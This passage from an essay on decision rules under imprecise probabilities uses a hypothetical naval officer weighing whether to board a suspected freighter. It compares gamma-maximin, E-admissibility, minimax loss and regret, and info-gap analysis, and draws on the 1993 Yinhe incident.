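| Make the ordinary check, board if it confirms | 12 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 5 |

A Bayesian officer who thinks the 2% and 10% rates are equally likely uses their average, 6%. The probability is then 13%, and the officer should leave the ship alone without an ordinary check.

Some theorists would instead keep the whole range of probabilities. The officer then applies Bayes' rule to each one separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains, and needs a rule for choosing a plan. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) contrasts three such rules, all of which reduce to ordinary expected loss when the set contains only one probability. Under *gamma-maximin*, the officer chooses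 the plan whose worst expected loss within the range is smallest. The worst expected losses are 91.7 for boarding, 18.8 for leaving the ship alone and 11.4 for checking, so the officer checks. Under *E-admissibility*, a plan is acceptable if it is best for at least one probability in the set. That excludes boarding straight away but allows both of the other plans. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with several others on a small numerical example.

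Gamma-maximin leads to more checking here, but the check helps only if the staff commits beforehand to boarding the ship after a confirmation. If the check confirms the allegation, the range moves up to between 46% and 81%, and the worst expected loss is 54 for boarding and 49 for leaving the ship alone. An officer who applies the rule again at that point will therefore leave the ship alone.

For someone with precise probabilities, free evidence is never worth avoiding. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022) shows that this theorem fails for sets of probabilities under several plausible decision rules. It argues for rules that permit a person to avoid free evidence over rules that require the person to avoid it.

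*Minimax loss* uses no probabilities and compares only the worst figures in the two outer columns. These are 100, 60 and 12, so under this rule the officer should check the *Corvina* and every other freighter at sea, whether or not a report mentions it. That is far more checking than expected loss would justify. The result also depends on averaging over the checker's mistakes. If the officer uses the worst single outcome instead, checking has a loss of 102, from a false confirmation followed by a boarding, and the officer should leave the ship alone without checking. If every plan could conceivably end in nuclear war, all the worst losses are equal and the rule cannot rank the plans.

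*Minimax regret* subtracts from each loss the smallest loss possible in the same situation. For the *Corvina* it gives the same answer as minimax loss, because the right decision always has a loss of 0. Suppose a guilty ship has already landed part of its cargo, which adds a loss of 200 that no action can prevent. The worst loss is then 200 for boarding, 205 for checking and 260 for leaving the ship alone, so an officer using minimax loss should board without a check. The worst regrets are still 100, 12 and 60, so an officer using minimax regret should check. Regret gives the more sensible answer, because harm that has already happened is not a reason to board a ship.

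But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the regret of the others. Suppose no check is possible, and the officer prefers leaving the ship alone to boarding it because the worst regret is 60 for leaving it and 100 for boarding. A planner then proposes raiding the port, with a loss of 150 if the ship is guilty and 1,000 if it is harmless. Nobody would choose the raid, but it raises the worst regret for leaving the ship alone to 110, while boarding stays at 100. The officer should now board, although nothing about the ship has changed.

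### Info-gap analysis

Ben-Haim (2018) notes in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* that adversaries deceive and innovate, so even the best estimate may be wrong in ways nobody can foresee. In his *info-gap* method, a planner first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it over the widest range of error in the estimate. That option may look worse than another if judged by the best estimate alone.

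Suppose the officer's best estimate for the *Corvina* is 8%, and the commander will accept an expected loss of up to 15. Leaving the ship alone meets that limit as long as the true probability is below 25%. Making the ordinary check and boarding after a confirmation meets it at any probability. The officer should therefore check, even though leaving the ship alone has a lower expected loss on the best estimate. As with gamma-maximin, the staff must then board after a confirmation, when its best estimate is only 46%. If the commander will accept only 10, checking exceeds the limit even on the best estimate, while leaving the ship alone meets it up to 17%, so the stricter limit leads to less checking.

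Ben-Haim's question is useful even to a staff that never adopts the method. US analysts in Vietnam saw unusual military preparations before the Tet offensive of January 1968, but assumed that the enemy would not fight during a sacred holiday. Ben-Haim, who acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, points out that changing this one assumption changes the meaning of all the other evidence. Similarly, an officer can ask which single sentence in a summary would reverse the decision if it were false, and have somebody check that sentence.

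Critics of info-gap doubt that it escapes the problems of the other rules. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* argues that its measure of robustness is local, because it works outwards from an estimate that may be far from the truth, and that it is really a worst-case rule. Mogensen and Thorstad (2021), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the closely related idea of robust satisficing is plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. I find this objection hard to answer. Knowing that a decision tolerates any probability up to 25% is reassuring only if the true figure probably isn't higher, say 40%. Ben-Haim (2012) accepts part of the connection, explaining that robust decisions are sometimes also good bets in terms of probability.

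### Actions that a staff can undo

These disputes matter less if the staff can take an action it can later reverse. Suppose it has a warship follow the *Corvina* at a distance, which adds a loss of 3 whatever the cargo. If the ship is harmless, its crew faces an unwelcome escort instead of an armed boarding. If it is guilty, the staff can probably still stop it later, so the remaining expected loss falls from 60 to 20. Following the ship is then better than ignoring it if 3 < 40 × p, which means p must be above 7.5%. Even the allegation on an unfamiliar topic, at 8%, is just enough to justify following the ship.

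Following the ship also gives the staff time for the stricter check. When the chance of escape grew by 10 percentage points an hour, the staff had to use the quick ordinary check at a probability of 31%, with a total expected loss of 11.6. If the warship cuts that growth to 1 point an hour, the staff can wait six hours for the stricter check, and the total falls to 8.7, including the loss of 3 for the warship.

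The *Yinhe* incident shows that such steps are only partly reversible, because a navy can withdraw a warship quickly but a public accusation is very hard to take back. The US Navy shadowed the ship for more than a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). US officials had at first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the ship around, but in August China made the dispute public and accused Washington of bullying.

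Even after the long pursuit, some officials still believed that the chemicals had been aboard when the ship left China and that somebody had unloaded or dumped them on the way. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," one told the Los Angeles Times. A staff that plans to follow a ship while it checks a summary should therefore start early and record every gap in its surveillance, because an empty hold is much weaker evidence that the ship never carried the cargo if somebody could have removed it unseen.
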